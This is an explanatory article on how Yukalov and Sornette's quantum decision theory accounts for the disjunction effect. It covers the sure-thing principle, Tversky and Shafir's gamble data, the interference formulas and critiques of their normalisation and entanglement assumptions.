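# Quantum decision theory's explanation of the disjunction effect

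## What is the disjunction effect, and which rule does it break?

The disjunction effect occurs when people take an option less often if they do not know how an event turned out than if they do know, whichever way it went. In the standard example, most people who have just won a bet will take it again, and so will most who have just lost it, but most who have not heard whether they won or lost will turn it down. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir named the effect in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992). A disjunction is an "or" statement, in this case "I won or I lost".

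The effect matters to decision theorists because it conflicts with the sure-thing principle, a rule of rational choice that few people dispute when they first hear it. Since 2008, Vyacheslav Yukalov and Didier Sornette, working at ETH Zürich, have offered an explanation called quantum decision theory (QDT). It computes the probability of a choice from vectors, as quantum mechanics computes the probability of a measurement result, and in that calculation two possibilities can partly cancel each other, as two waves can. They estimate that the cancellation should average about one quarter. In *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement* (2011), they stress that the decision maker need not be a quantum object. QDT is thus one of several quantum-like models, which use the probability rules of quantum theory without its physics.

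### The sure-thing principle

The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the principle in 1954 with a story. A businessman is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election matters to the purchase. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat were going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican were. Savage concluded that the businessman should buy, even though he does not know who will win.

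The rule applies to any two acts, f and g, and any event. If a person would prefer f to g whether they learned that the event had happened or that it had not, they should also prefer f to g without knowing whether it happened. Savage knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance" (quoted in Pearl, 2016, *The Sure-Thing Principle*).

Savage never made the sure-thing principle a formal axiom, because its wording depends on what a person knows, and his system had no definition of knowledge. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in a paper also titled *The Sure-Thing Principle*, describe how he used it informally to motivate two axioms that he could state exactly. Under P2, if two acts have the same result whenever some event fails to happen, the choice between them should not depend on what that shared result is. Under P3, someone who prefers one fixed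 result to another should still prefer it when the result arrives only if a particular event occurs. The experiments on the disjunction effect test the informal version, which the businessman used.

The principle applies only when the act does not influence the event. Pearl retells a variation by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the election is for mayor and the businessman believes that buying the property would help the Democrat win. If he also thinks that this Democrat would be a disaster for the city, he could sensibly buy after either result and still refuse to buy beforehand. This exception does not cover a repeated bet, because the first coin has already landed and agreeing to a second toss cannot change it.

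### The proof from the law of total probability

The sure-thing principle has a close relative in ordinary probability theory. Call accepting the second bet A and refusing it B, and call winning the first bet X₁ and losing it X₂. The law of total probability is the rule that the probability of a choice is the weighted average of its probabilities under each possible outcome:

P(A) = P(X₁) · P(A given X₁) + P(X₂) · P(A given X₂)

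The same equation holds with B in place of A, and with the same weights P(X₁) and P(X₂). Now suppose that people favour accepting under both outcomes:

P(A given X₁) > P(B given X₁) and P(A given X₂) > P(B given X₂)

Multiplying the inequality for a win by P(X₁) and the inequality for a loss by P(X₂), then adding the results, gives P(A) > P(B). If people favour an option after a win and also favour it after a loss, they must therefore favour it when the outcome is unknown. Yukalov and Sornette prove this in the same way for any number of outcomes.

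The law has a second consequence, which is easier to test. A weighted average always lies between the numbers it averages. If 70% of people accept after a win and 60% after a loss, then the share that accepts without knowing should be between 60% and 70%, however likely they think a win is.

This theorem differs from Savage's principle, though. In the proof, "A is preferred to B" means "A is more probable than B", which turns a claim about what someone ought to want into a claim about how often people choose. Pearl argues that Savage's principle does not follow from probability theory, because acts are not passively observed events. In observational records, smokers might succeed at something more often than non-smokers among men, and also among women, but less often in the whole population. Such reversals, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox, do occur. They arise because the proportion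 of men differs between smokers and non-smokers, so the two groups' averages have different weights. Deliberate acts cannot produce this reversal if they do not change the probability of the event. The expected utilities of the acts are then averages with the same weights, and the argument above holds with utilities in place of probabilities.

### The two-stage gamble

Tversky and Shafir asked people to imagine that they had just played a game with even odds of winning $200 or losing $100, which gains the player $50 on average. In one version of the question they had won, in another they had lost, and in a third they did not yet know the result. Each version ended with an offer to play the same game again, with no real money involved.

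They ran the study in two ways. In one, the same 98 people answered all three versions: the win first, the loss seven days later, and the unknown outcome ten days after that. In the other, three separate groups of 71 people each answered a single version. Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos (2020), in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, set the acceptance rates side by side:

| Design | After a win | After a loss | Outcome unknown |
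|---|---|---|---|
| Same 98 people, days apart | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Separate groups of 71 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

For a fair coin, the law of total probability predicts that the 98 people would accept at a rate of 0.64 when they did not know the outcome. The observed rate was 0.36, well below the range from 0.59 to 0.69. The separate groups gave nearly the same result, so the effect did not depend on people having answered the earlier versions. That evidence is somewhat weaker, though, because with 71 people in a group, the drop from 0.57 to 0.38 is only a little over two standard errors.

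The days between questions probably mattered, because Tversky and Shafir found that people obeyed the sure-thing principle once they had been made aware of their preferences under each outcome. They explained the effect by proposing that winners and losers have different reasons to play again, whereas someone who does not know the outcome has no clear reason.

They also asked students to imagine that they had just taken a tough university exam and could now buy a nonrefundable vacation. In one version they had passed, in another they had failed, and in a third they did not yet know the result. Passing and failing correspond to winning and losing in the gamble. As in the gamble, the majority chose to buy when the result was known, whether it was a pass or a fail, but not when it was unknown.

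### One person, a group average and a majority

Researchers have used the name "disjunction effect" for three different findings, and much of the argument over the effect comes from running them together.

The term "disjunction effect" has three meanings. The first is a breach of the sure-thing principle by a single person, who accepts a second gamble after winning the first, accepts it after losing, and refuses it when the outcome is unknown. Someone who refuses in both known cases and accepts in the unknown one also breaks the principle. The second applies to a group, in which a smaller share of people accept when the outcome is unknown than after either a win or a loss. Recent work, including that of Broekaert and colleagues, usually uses the term this way. The third is a reversed majority, in which more than half accept after a win and more than half after a loss, but fewer than half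 accept without knowing the outcome. Tversky and Shafir described their result in these terms, and Yukalov and Sornette follow them.

When the majority choice reverses under an unknown outcome, the acceptance rate for that outcome always falls outside the range of the two known-outcome rates, because it is on the opposite side of one half from both. It can also fall outside that range without a reversal. For example, acceptance rates of 0.90 and 0.80 for the known outcomes and 0.60 for the unknown outcome would show the group effect, even though a majority accepts in all three cases.

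Neither group-level finding proves that any individual broke the principle. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025), in *The Disjunction Effect Does Not Violate the Law of Total Probability*, imagine a population in which half the people would play again only after a win, the other half only after a loss, and nobody without knowing the outcome. The rates of playing again are 0.5 after a win, 0.5 after a loss and 0 when the outcome is unknown. This is a large group effect, but the principle doesn't apply to any of these people, because none of them makes the same choice after both outcomes. It is also possible for everyone to break the principle without any group effect. If half the people play again when they know the outcome, whether it was a win or a loss, and refuse when they don't, while the other half do the reverse, all three rates are 0.5.

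They also work out when averages alone would prove that someone broke the principle. If 90% accept after a win and 80% after a loss, at most 30% refuse in at least one case, so at least 70% accept in both. An unknown-outcome rate below 70% would then prove a breach. In general, the lower limit is the sum of the two known rates minus one. For the 98 people in the gamble, it is 0.69 + 0.59 − 1 = 0.28, and the observed rate of 0.36 is above it. A population could have exactly the 1992 averages without anyone breaking the principle: 28% always accept, 41% accept after a win but not after a loss, and 31% accept after a loss but not after a win, with 8% of the population coming from the last two groups and also accepting when they don't know the outcome.

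The record of individual answers rules that population out. Broekaert and colleagues list the share of people who gave each of the eight possible combinations of answers, and multiplying each share by 98 gives the number of people. For comparison, the last column below shows the number expected if each person's three answers had been statistically independent, given the overall acceptance rates.

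| After a win | After a loss | Unknown | People | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept | accept | accept | 14 | 14.4 |
| accept | accept | refuse | 26 | 25.9 |
| accept | refuse | accept | 11 | 9.9 |
| accept | refuse | refuse | 17 | 17.8 |
| refuse | accept | accept | 6 | 6.3 |
| refuse | accept | refuse | 12 | 11.4 |
| refuse | refuse | accept | 4 | 4.4 |
| refuse | refuse | refuse | 8 | 7.9 |

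Forty people accepted after both a win and a loss, but 26 of them refused when the outcome was unknown. Another four did the opposite, accepting only when the outcome was unknown. In total, 30 of the 52 people to whom the sure-thing principle applied broke it. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against the principle as a description of behaviour.

Broekaert and colleagues doubt that a run of accept, accept, refuse shows a settled preference. People do not always answer the same question in the same way, and if each answer is partly random, the run may be chance. The last column of the table supports this doubt. Independent answers would have produced almost exactly the observed counts, so the individual patterns add hardly any information to the three averages. If answers are partly random, the disjunction effect is still there, but it is a change in people's probabilities of accepting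 rather than in their fixed preferences. A theory still has to explain why those probabilities fell to 0.36, the quantity QDT aims to compute.

Strictly, the disjunction effect cannot break the law of total probability, as Gelastopoulos and Le Mens point out, although many authors have written that it does. The law connects probabilities within one situation, and telling someone "you won" creates a new situation. The chance of accepting after an announced win may differ from the chance of accepting after a win that nobody has announced, and the law can still hold in each situation separately. The experiment contradicts an extra assumption, that people who do not know the outcome choose like an average of people who do. Broekaert and colleagues make a similar concession when they ask readers to understand "violation of the law" as the violation of a prediction derived from it. Gelastopoulos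 and Le Mens argue that the assumption never had any justification, so its failure is no reason to adopt a new kind of probability. Broekaert and colleagues instead treat the failure as a regularity that a model of choice should reproduce.

### Adding before squaring

Quantum theory has a different rule for combining possibilities. Suppose a result can come about by two routes. In ordinary probability, the probability of the result is the sum of the two routes' probabilities. In quantum theory, each route has a probability amplitude, a complex number whose squared size is a probability. An amplitude is like an arrow with a length and a direction. When nothing settles which route was taken, quantum theory adds the two arrows tip to tail, then squares the length of the resulting arrow to get the probability of the result.

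Take two routes with probabilities 0.16 and 0.09, so that their arrows have lengths 0.4 and 0.3. Ordinary addition gives 0.25. If the arrows point the same way, the total length is 0.7 and the probability is 0.49. If they point in opposite directions, the length is 0.1 and the probability is 0.01. At right angles the length is 0.5, which gives back the ordinary 0.25. For amplitudes a and b with an angle Δ between them, the formula is:

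|a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2 |a| |b| cos Δ

The first two terms are the ordinary sum. The third, the cross term, has no counterpart in the law of total probability. In the example, it can take any value from −0.24 to +0.24, depending on the angle.

In the gamble, the two routes to acceptance are "I won, and I play again" and "I lost, and I play again". A person who knows the outcome has only one route open, so no cross term arises. When the outcome is unknown, both routes are open, and a negative cross term would pull acceptance below the classical average. However, the formula alone does not fix the angle, which determines the cross term's sign and size. Yukalov and Sornette compare this use of quantum mathematics to the history of differential equations, which mathematicians first developed to describe the motion of planets and later applied to unrelated problems.

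## How does the theory represent two intentions with two forms each?

QDT dates from 25 February 2008, when Yukalov and Sornette posted the preprint *Quantum Decision Theory*. It already explained the disjunction effect by interference, and its abstract reported that the theory agreed with experiments without any adjustable parameters. They gave a full derivation in their 2011 paper in *Theory and Decision*.

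The physicist Niels Bohr compared thinking with quantum physics from 1929 onwards. According to Yukalov and Sornette's *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* (2013), he likened deliberation between several possible actions to interference between quantum states. In 2006 the psychologists Busemeyer, Wang and Townsend suggested that interference might occur in decisions. Yukalov and Sornette acknowledge this work but call such earlier attempts ad hoc, because no general theory predicted when interference should appear or how large it should be.

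Yukalov and Sornette apply quantum mathematics to decision makers, who need not be quantum objects, because many causes of a choice are inaccessible. They compare emotions and subconscious processes to hidden variables, the unobserved quantities that some physicists have supposed underlie quantum probabilities. A physicist can calculate those probabilities without specifying any hidden variables, and Yukalov and Sornette want to do the same for choices. The analogy is a motive for trying the quantum rule, but it gives no reason to expect that emotions combine in that way.

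### Four combinations, four directions

In QDT, an intention is something a person considers doing or learning, and its representations are the specific forms it can take. In the gamble, one intention is to decide about the second bet, and its representations are accepting (A) and refusing (B). The other is to learn the result of the first bet, and its representations are learning of a win (X₁) and learning of a loss (X₂). "Intention" is an odd word for the result, since a player can intend to learn the result but not to learn of a win. The mathematics requires only two mutually exclusive alternatives, and later papers mostly use the word "events" instead.

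Taking one representation of each intention gives four combinations. Each has its own vector of length one:

- |AX₁⟩: accept, having won
- |AX₂⟩: accept, having lost
- |BX₁⟩: refuse, having won
- |BX₂⟩: refuse, having lost

The brackets are physicists' notation for a vector, and the letters inside are only a label. Because the combinations exclude one another, their vectors are mutually perpendicular and span a four-dimensional space. Yukalov and Sornette call this space the "space of mind".

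The decision maker's state of mind, the strategic state, is a vector in this space:

|ψ⟩ = c₁₁|AX₁⟩ + c₁₂|AX₂⟩ + c₂₁|BX₁⟩ + c₂₂|BX₂⟩

The four coefficients are probability amplitudes, and their squared sizes add up to one. Everyone has their own strategic state, which can change as their information and circumstances change. Two people in the same state may still choose differently, as may one person on two independent occasions, so the theory predicts only how often each choice occurs.

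When the outcome is unknown, the choice is between two prospects: accepting, whether the first bet was a win or a loss (AX), and refusing in the same circumstances (BX). Each prospect also has a vector:

|π_A⟩ = a₁|AX₁⟩ + a₂|AX₂⟩

|π_B⟩ = b₁|BX₁⟩ + b₂|BX₂⟩

The weights a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ are also complex numbers. Unlike a strategic state, which always has length one, a prospect state may have any length. The interference term depends on this freedom.

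The probability of a prospect follows from the two vectors:

p(π) = |⟨π|ψ⟩|²

Here ⟨π|ψ⟩ is the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the complex conjugate of each coefficient of π by the matching coefficient of ψ and adding up the results. The complex conjugate of a number has the same size and the opposite angle. For two ordinary arrows of length one, the inner product is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

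### Expanding the square

The state |π_A⟩ contains neither |BX₁⟩ nor |BX₂⟩, so only two products remain in the probability of accepting:

p(AX) = |a₁\*c₁₁ + a₂\*c₁₂|²

The asterisks mark complex conjugates. This is the sum of two arrows, squared, and it expands in the same way as the earlier formula for |a + b|²:

p(AX) = |a₁c₁₁|² + |a₂c₁₂|² + 2 |a₁c₁₁| |a₂c₁₂| cos Δ

where Δ is the angle between the arrows. Yukalov and Sornette read the first term as the joint probability of accepting and having won, p(AX₁), and the second as the joint probability of accepting and having lost, p(AX₂). They call cos Δ the uncertainty factor, φ(AX). The formula becomes:

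p(AX) = p(AX₁) + p(AX₂) + q(AX)

q(AX) = 2φ(AX) √(p(AX₁) p(AX₂))

The sum p(AX₁) + p(AX₂) is the utility factor, f(AX), and q(AX) is the interference term. The probability of refusing has the same form, with B in place of A.

The joint probabilities in the formula are calculated as in the law of total probability, using acceptance rates from people who know the outcome. QDT therefore starts by assuming that people who don't know the outcome choose like an average of people who do, and then adds a correction to that average. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens reject the starting assumption.

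Interference can be strong only when both routes to a choice are reasonably likely, because the square root limits the size of the interference term. If p(AX₁) is 0.49 and p(AX₂) is 0.01, the term can be no larger than 0.14 in either direction. If both probabilities are 0.25, which gives the same sum, it can reach 0.5.

Take a person for whom all four joint probabilities are 0.25. Whether they know that they won or know that they lost, they are as likely to accept as to refuse. Let the angle be 120° for accepting and 60° for refusing:

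| | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Joint probability with a win | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Joint probability with a loss | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Utility factor, f | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Angle, Δ | 120° | 60° |
| Uncertainty factor, φ | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Interference term, q | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Probability, p = f + q | 0.25 | 0.75 |

All the arrows have length 0.5. Two arrows 120° apart add up to an arrow of length 0.5, whose square is 0.25. Two arrows 60° apart add up to an arrow of length 0.87, whose square is 0.75. So a person who is indifferent after either result refuses with probability 0.75 when the result is unknown.

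The two angles depend on each other. With 120° for accepting and 90° for refusing, the probabilities would be 0.25 and 0.5, which add up to 0.75 instead of 1. Yukalov and Sornette exclude such cases by requiring the interference terms to add up to zero, a condition they call interference alternation. They attribute the wider angle for accepting to uncertainty aversion, a preference for known risks over unknown ones.

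### Entangled prospects and entangled minds

Yukalov and Sornette write that interference appears when someone decides about a "composite entangled prospect". They explain entanglement with the example of a person who wants to marry and become rich. The person has two possible spouses, here called M and N, and two ways to become rich, working hard (W) and being a gangster (G). A general prospect state has a coefficient for each of the four combinations: |MW⟩, |MG⟩, |NW⟩ and |NG⟩.

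Suppose the person weighs the spouses without thinking about careers, and the careers without thinking about spouses. The coefficient of each combination is then one spouse weight times one career weight, and the state is separable, or "disentangled". But suppose that M dislikes gangsters, while N finds hard workers dull and wants money quickly. Only two combinations remain, marrying M and working hard, or marrying N and turning to crime:

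c₁₁|MW⟩ + c₂₂|NG⟩

Separate weights for spouse and career cannot produce this state, because any weights that allowed both spouses and both careers would also allow M with the gangster career. The state is entangled, and its counterpart in physics is a Bell state.

The gamble does not fit this definition. The prospect of accepting can be written as a product:

a₁|AX₁⟩ + a₂|AX₂⟩ = |A⟩ ⊗ (a₁|X₁⟩ + a₂|X₂⟩)

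The sign ⊗ joins a vector for one intention to a vector for the other, which gives a separable state. The 2011 paper lists the corresponding marriage prospect, marrying M with the career left open, among its examples of disentangled states. The prospect that produces the interference is therefore not entangled by the paper's definition.

*Positive operator-valued measures in quantum decision theory* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2015) later changed the definition. It accepts that the vector is formally separable but says that this does not matter, and it applies the terms "separable" and "entangled" to the prospect operator |π⟩⟨π| instead. This operator, which turns a strategic state into a probability, counts as separable only if it can be built from the operators for definite events, such as "accepted" and "won". The operator for AX cannot be, because it also contains pieces that link a win to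 a loss, such as |X₁⟩⟨X₂|. The new definition is consistent, but under it the claim that only entangled prospects interfere is nearly true by definition. Winning and losing can interfere only if the operator contains pieces that link them, and "entangled" now means that it does.

The requirement that the strategic state be entangled matters more, because a product state can rule out interference. Suppose the state is a product of an attitude to the second bet and an attitude to the first result, and both prospects have the same weights for a win and a loss. The angle between the win part and the loss part is then the same for accepting as for refusing, so the two interference terms have the same sign and can add up to zero only if both are zero. Yukalov and Sornette derive this result in general form.

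The person in the table has an entangled strategic state, because the angles are 120° and 60°. Yet the four joint probabilities are equal, so whether this person accepts is statistically independent of whether they won. The connection between the two intentions exists only in the angles. In QDT, the choices of people who know the result reveal the joint probabilities but not the angles, so data from the known-outcome questions cannot show this connection.

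However, an entangled strategic state is not enough to produce interference. *Quantum probabilities of composite events in quantum measurements with multimode states* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2013) gives a Bell state as a counterexample. In the gamble, this state would describe someone who accepts only after a win and refuses only after a loss. Each choice then has only one route, so there is no second route to interfere with it.

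### When interference can occur

The 2011 paper states two necessary conditions for interference. The mind must have at least two dimensions, and there must be some uncertainty.

The first condition is needed because if every intention has only one representation, there is only one combination, and its probability is 1. Two dimensions are still too few, because the interference terms must cancel. At least two prospects must therefore have non-zero terms, and each needs two combinations of its own. For prospects such as AX and BX, the smallest mind space that allows interference has four dimensions, the same number as in the gamble.

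The argument for the uncertainty condition is weaker. Yukalov and Sornette argue that when a prospect state coincides with the strategic state, its probability is 1, so no interference can arise. But suppose that both states are (|AX₁⟩ + |AX₂⟩)/√2. Each route then contributes 0.25 to the probability, and the cross term contributes the other 0.5. By the theory's own formula, the probability reaches 1 only because of interference.

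Yukalov and Sornette give a better version in their 2013 paper on the conditions for interference. They rule out interference for a simple event, for a set of mutually exclusive simple events, and for a combination of definite events such as "accept, having won". They allow it only when one part of the combination remains unresolved. The relevant uncertainty is therefore about the first result, not the person's choice. They use this classification to question a quantum explanation of Gallup polls in which people's answers about the honesty of Bill Clinton and Al Gore depended on which man they were asked about first. Each respondent gave a definite answer to each question, so Yukalov and Sornette see no unresolved event and no need for interference.

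The theory's usual illustration is the double-slit experiment. A particle passes through a screen with two slits and reaches a detector behind it. The two routes interfere unless something reveals which slit the particle went through. The detector corresponds to the second bet, and the slits to winning and losing the first.

### An ordinary measurement of the choice shows no interference

The four-dimensional space does not produce interference by itself. In ordinary quantum mechanics, a measurement of whether the person accepts, and of nothing else, has the operator |A⟩⟨A| ⊗ 1. This is a projector. It keeps the part of the strategic state that involves accepting, whatever the first result was, and discards the rest. The probability of accepting is the squared length of the part it keeps:

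p(A) = |c₁₁|² + |c₁₂|²

The squared length has no cross term because |AX₁⟩ and |AX₂⟩ are perpendicular, so Pythagoras's theorem applies. For the person in the table, the probability is 0.5, as in the law of total probability. Yukalov and Sornette obtain the same interference-free formula for the probability of a separate event.

The interference comes from representing the prospect by a single vector. The states |AX₁⟩ and |AX₂⟩ span a plane, and the projector measures how much of the strategic state lies anywhere in it. The prospect state |π_A⟩ picks out one direction in that plane. With equal weights this is the direction "win plus loss", and perpendicular to it is the direction "win minus loss". A physicist could perform a measurement with four possible results, using vectors of length one along both directions in the "accept" plane and both in the "refuse" plane. For the person in the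 table, the probabilities would be:

| Direction | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Win plus loss | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Win minus loss | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Both together | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Each result shows interference, but the interference cancels when the two results for the same choice are added. QDT uses only the row for "win plus loss". If each weight is 1, the prospect vectors have length √2 instead of 1, which doubles the probabilities in that row to 0.25 and 0.75. They add up to 1 because, for this strategic state, the omitted row happens to contain half of the total probability.

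Most strategic states do not have this property. With all weights equal to 1, the two prospect probabilities add up to:

p(AX) + p(BX) = 1 + 2 Re(c₁₁c₁₂\* + c₂₁c₂₂\*)

Re means the real part of a complex number. The total is 1 only if the real part of the bracket is zero. If all four coefficients are +½, a natural way to describe someone with no leaning, the formula gives a probability of 1 for accepting and 1 for refusing. For the state (|AX₁⟩ + |AX₂⟩)/√2, which contains no tendency to refuse, it gives a "probability" of 2 for accepting.

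Using a different operator would not fix this. Suppose an operator gives the probability of accepting for every strategic state, and a person in state |AX₁⟩ or |AX₂⟩ is certain to accept. For any combination of these two states, the probability is then 1 plus a possible cross term. If the cross term is negative for one combination, reversing the sign of the loss part makes it positive, and the probability exceeds 1. The cross term must therefore be zero. Smaller weights would keep the probabilities from exceeding 1, but a person in state |AX₁⟩ would then no longer be certain to accept.

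Yukalov and Sornette's *Mathematical Structure of Quantum Decision Theory* (2008) avoids impossible totals by requiring the prospect operators to add up to one, though only in a "weak sense", for the strategic state of the person deciding. The 2011 paper likewise requires a set of prospect states whose probabilities add up to one. It compares the states' unequal lengths to a scattering experiment, where single particles and clusters have different weights.

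This makes each calculation consistent, but a set of prospect states that works for one person may fail for another, or for the same person after a change of mind. If the angle for accepting in the first table moved from 120° to 90° and everything else stayed the same, the total would rise to 1.25. The weights would have to change to bring the total back to 1, and they can change in many ways. For the person whose coefficients are all +½, one set of weights that meets this requirement gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, another gives 0.25 and 0.75, and a third gives 0.75 and 0.25. The strategic state is the same each time, so the prediction depends on weights that the theory does not supply.

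### The reply: measuring an uncertain event

From 2013 the authors defended the single vector as the correct description of a different kind of measurement. They agree that an ordinary measurement of A shows no interference. The player who doesn't know the result, they argue, is in a situation that involves an event without a definite answer. Yukalov and Sornette call this a measurement under uncertainty, and they represent the unresolved result by one vector:

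|X⟩ = b₁|X₁⟩ + b₂|X₂⟩

In the 2015 paper on operator measures, Yukalov and Sornette distinguish two ways of joining a win and a loss. The "standard union" is the ordinary "or", and its probabilities add. The "uncertain union" is the vector |X⟩, and its parts interfere. In *Quantum theory of measurements as quantum decision theory* (2015), they explain that the squared sizes of an uncertain event's weights need not add up to one because nobody observes the event directly.

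The distinction answers part of the objection by making clear that the theory is not describing an ordinary measurement of A. It also exposes an extra assumption, that not knowing whether one has won is an uncertain union rather than a standard one. Quantum theory does not require this assumption. If a coin has landed and the player hasn't seen it, the standard union can also be used, and it gives the law of total probability. The double-slit comparison does not establish the assumption either, because the two routes interfere at a detector only if no trace of the slit remains anywhere, even one that nobody reads. In the four-dimensional space, the labels X₁ and X₂ are such a trace, and they survive the choice.

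The reply also doesn't solve the problem of the totals. The authors say that the prospect operators form a positive operator-valued measure, a standard tool for describing general quantum measurements. The operators in such a measure must add up to the identity, the operator that leaves every vector unchanged, so that the probabilities add up to 1 for every state. Both 2015 papers, like the 2013 paper, state this condition for the prospects. But the gamble has only two prospects, and each operator covers a single direction, so together they cover at most two of the space's four directions and cannot add up to the identity. The missing directions are the "win minus loss" ones, and including them would cancel the interference.

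A year later, Yukalov and Sornette weakened the condition in *Inconclusive quantum measurements and decisions under uncertainty* (2016). They treat the weights b₁ and b₂ as random numbers and suggest that the operators need to add up to the identity only on average. This condition can be met, for example, if b₁ is 1 and b₂ has size 1 and a completely random angle. But the links between winning and losing then also average to zero. If the weights are independent of people's strategic states, the average interference term for accepting is zero, and the average acceptance rate returns to the classical value. Individuals could still have large interference terms, some positive and some negative, but in Tversky and Shafir's experiment the acceptance rate for the whole group was far below the classical value.

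In the 2013 paper, Yukalov and Sornette expect interference to average zero when people have no preference between the options, and call this "interference symmetry". They say that human biases and feelings break the symmetry. The direction of the disjunction effect therefore comes from an assumption about psychology, which is consistent with the vectors but does not follow from them.

Later accounts keep the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. In *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* (2020), the operators form "a kind of" positive operator-valued measure, and in *Tossing Quantum Coins and Dice* (2021), the probability formula holds provided that a normalisation condition is met. Yukalov and Sornette advised readers in 2016 that, for practical purposes, they can use the final formulas "as given prescriptions, without studying their justification". The probability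 of each prospect is the sum of a utility factor f and an interference term q. The utility factors add up to 1, and the interference terms add up to 0. With two options, and with f taken from people who know the outcome, only q(AX) remains unknown.

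## How can interference reverse a choice that both outcomes favour?

In QDT, most people can favour accepting the second bet after a win, and also after a loss, and still refuse it when they don't know the result. This happens if interference moves enough probability from accepting to refusing.

### What accepting loses, refusing gains

The probability of each prospect is its utility factor plus its interference term:

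p(AX) = f(AX) + q(AX)

p(BX) = f(BX) + q(BX)

A person who does not know the result must either accept or refuse, so the two probabilities add up to 1. People who do know the result must also accept or refuse, so the two utility factors add up to 1 as well. Adding the equations gives 1 = 1 + q(AX) + q(BX), and therefore:

q(AX) + q(BX) = 0

This result, called interference alternation, holds for any number of prospects by the same proof. With three or more, the proof doesn't determine how the gains and losses are divided among them. For example, one prospect might lose 0.20 while two others gain 0.15 and 0.05.

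The result follows from the theory's assumption that the probabilities and the utility factors each sum to 1, and it requires both conditions. If the strategic state's four coefficients are all +½ and every prospect weight is 1/√2, the probabilities of accepting and refusing are 0.5 each, so they sum to 1. But each utility factor is only 0.25 and each interference term is +0.25, so the interference terms sum to 0.5. Yukalov and Sornette (2009), in *Processing Information in Quantum Decision Theory*, normalise the utility factors to make them independent of the units of measurement, but the step does more than that. A utility factor is part of a probability, so it can't be rescaled without adjusting the rest of the equation. Requiring the utility factors to sum to 1 therefore excludes some combinations of states and weights that the condition on the probabilities allows.

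Experimental data always satisfy the alternation condition. If 28 fewer people in every hundred accept when the result is unknown, 28 more must refuse, whatever theory is correct. The 2011 paper notes that the two interference terms in the gamble have opposite signs, "in agreement with" the condition, but any other pair of acceptance rates would have agreed with it too. Calculated this way, q is the difference between how often people choose an option when the result is unknown and when it is known.

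Yukalov and Sornette call alternation "a pivotal feature" of their explanation and say that earlier proposals about interference in decisions lacked it. They argue that interference alone does not explain why people stop acting. Something must lower the probability of accepting and raise the probability of refusing, and alternation makes these changes equal in size, so one number describes both. They also say that their equations would be incomplete without alternation, but alternation follows from the normalisation conditions, so equations that include those conditions are already complete.

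### How much probability has to move

Suppose that accepting has the larger utility factor. Refusing becomes the more probable choice when:

f(BX) + q(BX) > f(AX) + q(AX)

By alternation, q(AX) equals −q(BX). Substituting this and rearranging gives the reversal condition:

q(BX) > ½ [f(AX) − f(BX)]

Yukalov and Sornette's *Mathematical Structure of Quantum Decision Theory* gives the condition for this reversal in Proposition 11. Each option's utility factor is the sum of two joint probabilities. To reverse the choice, the interference that favours refusing must exceed half the difference between the two sums, because it lowers the probability of accepting by the same amount as it raises the probability of refusing.

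Since the utility factors add to 1, the right-hand side also equals f(AX) − ½. If an average of 70% accept when they know the result, the threshold is 0.20. In the earlier example, with acceptance rates of 0.90 after a win, 0.80 after a loss and 0.60 when the result is unknown, the threshold is 0.35. The magnitude of the interference term is only 0.25, so a majority still accepts.

Written this way, the condition means only that fewer than half accept when the result is unknown. Yukalov and Sornette say it "always holds" when experimenters observe the disjunction effect. It must hold if the effect means a reversed majority and q comes from the same data. The condition is a prediction only when q comes from another source, which the quarter law is meant to provide.

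The proof uses only the averages. If 80% accept after a win and 40% after a loss, the average is 0.60, and any interference above 0.10 reverses the overall preference for accepting, even though a majority refuses after a loss. Yukalov and Sornette therefore treat the disjunction effect as a special case of a broader "inversion paradox", in which people choose the option with the smaller utility factor because the other seems more uncertain.

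The interference formula imposes one limit that data could contradict. The interference term for refusing can be no larger than 2√(p(BX₁) p(BX₂)), which never exceeds p(BX₁) + p(BX₂) = f(BX). Not knowing the result can therefore at most double the probability of refusing. Someone who refuses 10% of the time after a win and 10% of the time after a loss can refuse at most 20% of the time without knowing the result.

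If a person is certain to accept after either result, both routes to refusing have probability 0. Interference must then also be zero, so the person must accept when the result is unknown. Savage's businessman therefore obeys the sure-thing principle in QDT if he is certain of his choice in both cases. QDT can explain violations only by people whose choices are partly random even when they know the outcome. On this account, the 26 people who accepted after both a win and a loss but refused when the result was unknown did not have settled preferences, as Broekaert and colleagues also suspect.

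The limit also applies to groups, because doubling every individual's probability of refusing doubles the average. If more than 75% of a group accept on average when they know the result, fewer than 25% refuse, and interference cannot raise that share to one half. An experiment in which most of such a group refused when they did not know the result would count against the formula, provided that the known-outcome rates supply its joint probabilities, as Yukalov and Sornette assume.

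### The 1992 gamble, step by step

Yukalov and Sornette apply the formulas to the 98 people who answered all three versions of Tversky and Shafir's question. The coin was fair, so each joint probability is half the corresponding known-outcome rate.

| | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Rate after a win | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Rate after a loss | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Joint probability with a win | 0.345 | 0.155 |
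| Joint probability with a loss | 0.295 | 0.205 |
| Utility factor, f | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Observed rate, outcome unknown, p | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Interference term, q = p − f | −0.28 | +0.28 |
| Largest possible size of q | 0.638 | 0.357 |
| Uncertainty factor, φ | −0.439 | +0.785 |
| Angle, Δ | 116° | 38° |

An interference term of 0.14 for refusing, half the difference between 0.64 and 0.36, would make the two choices equally likely, and a larger term would reverse the preference. The actual term is 0.28, twice that threshold.

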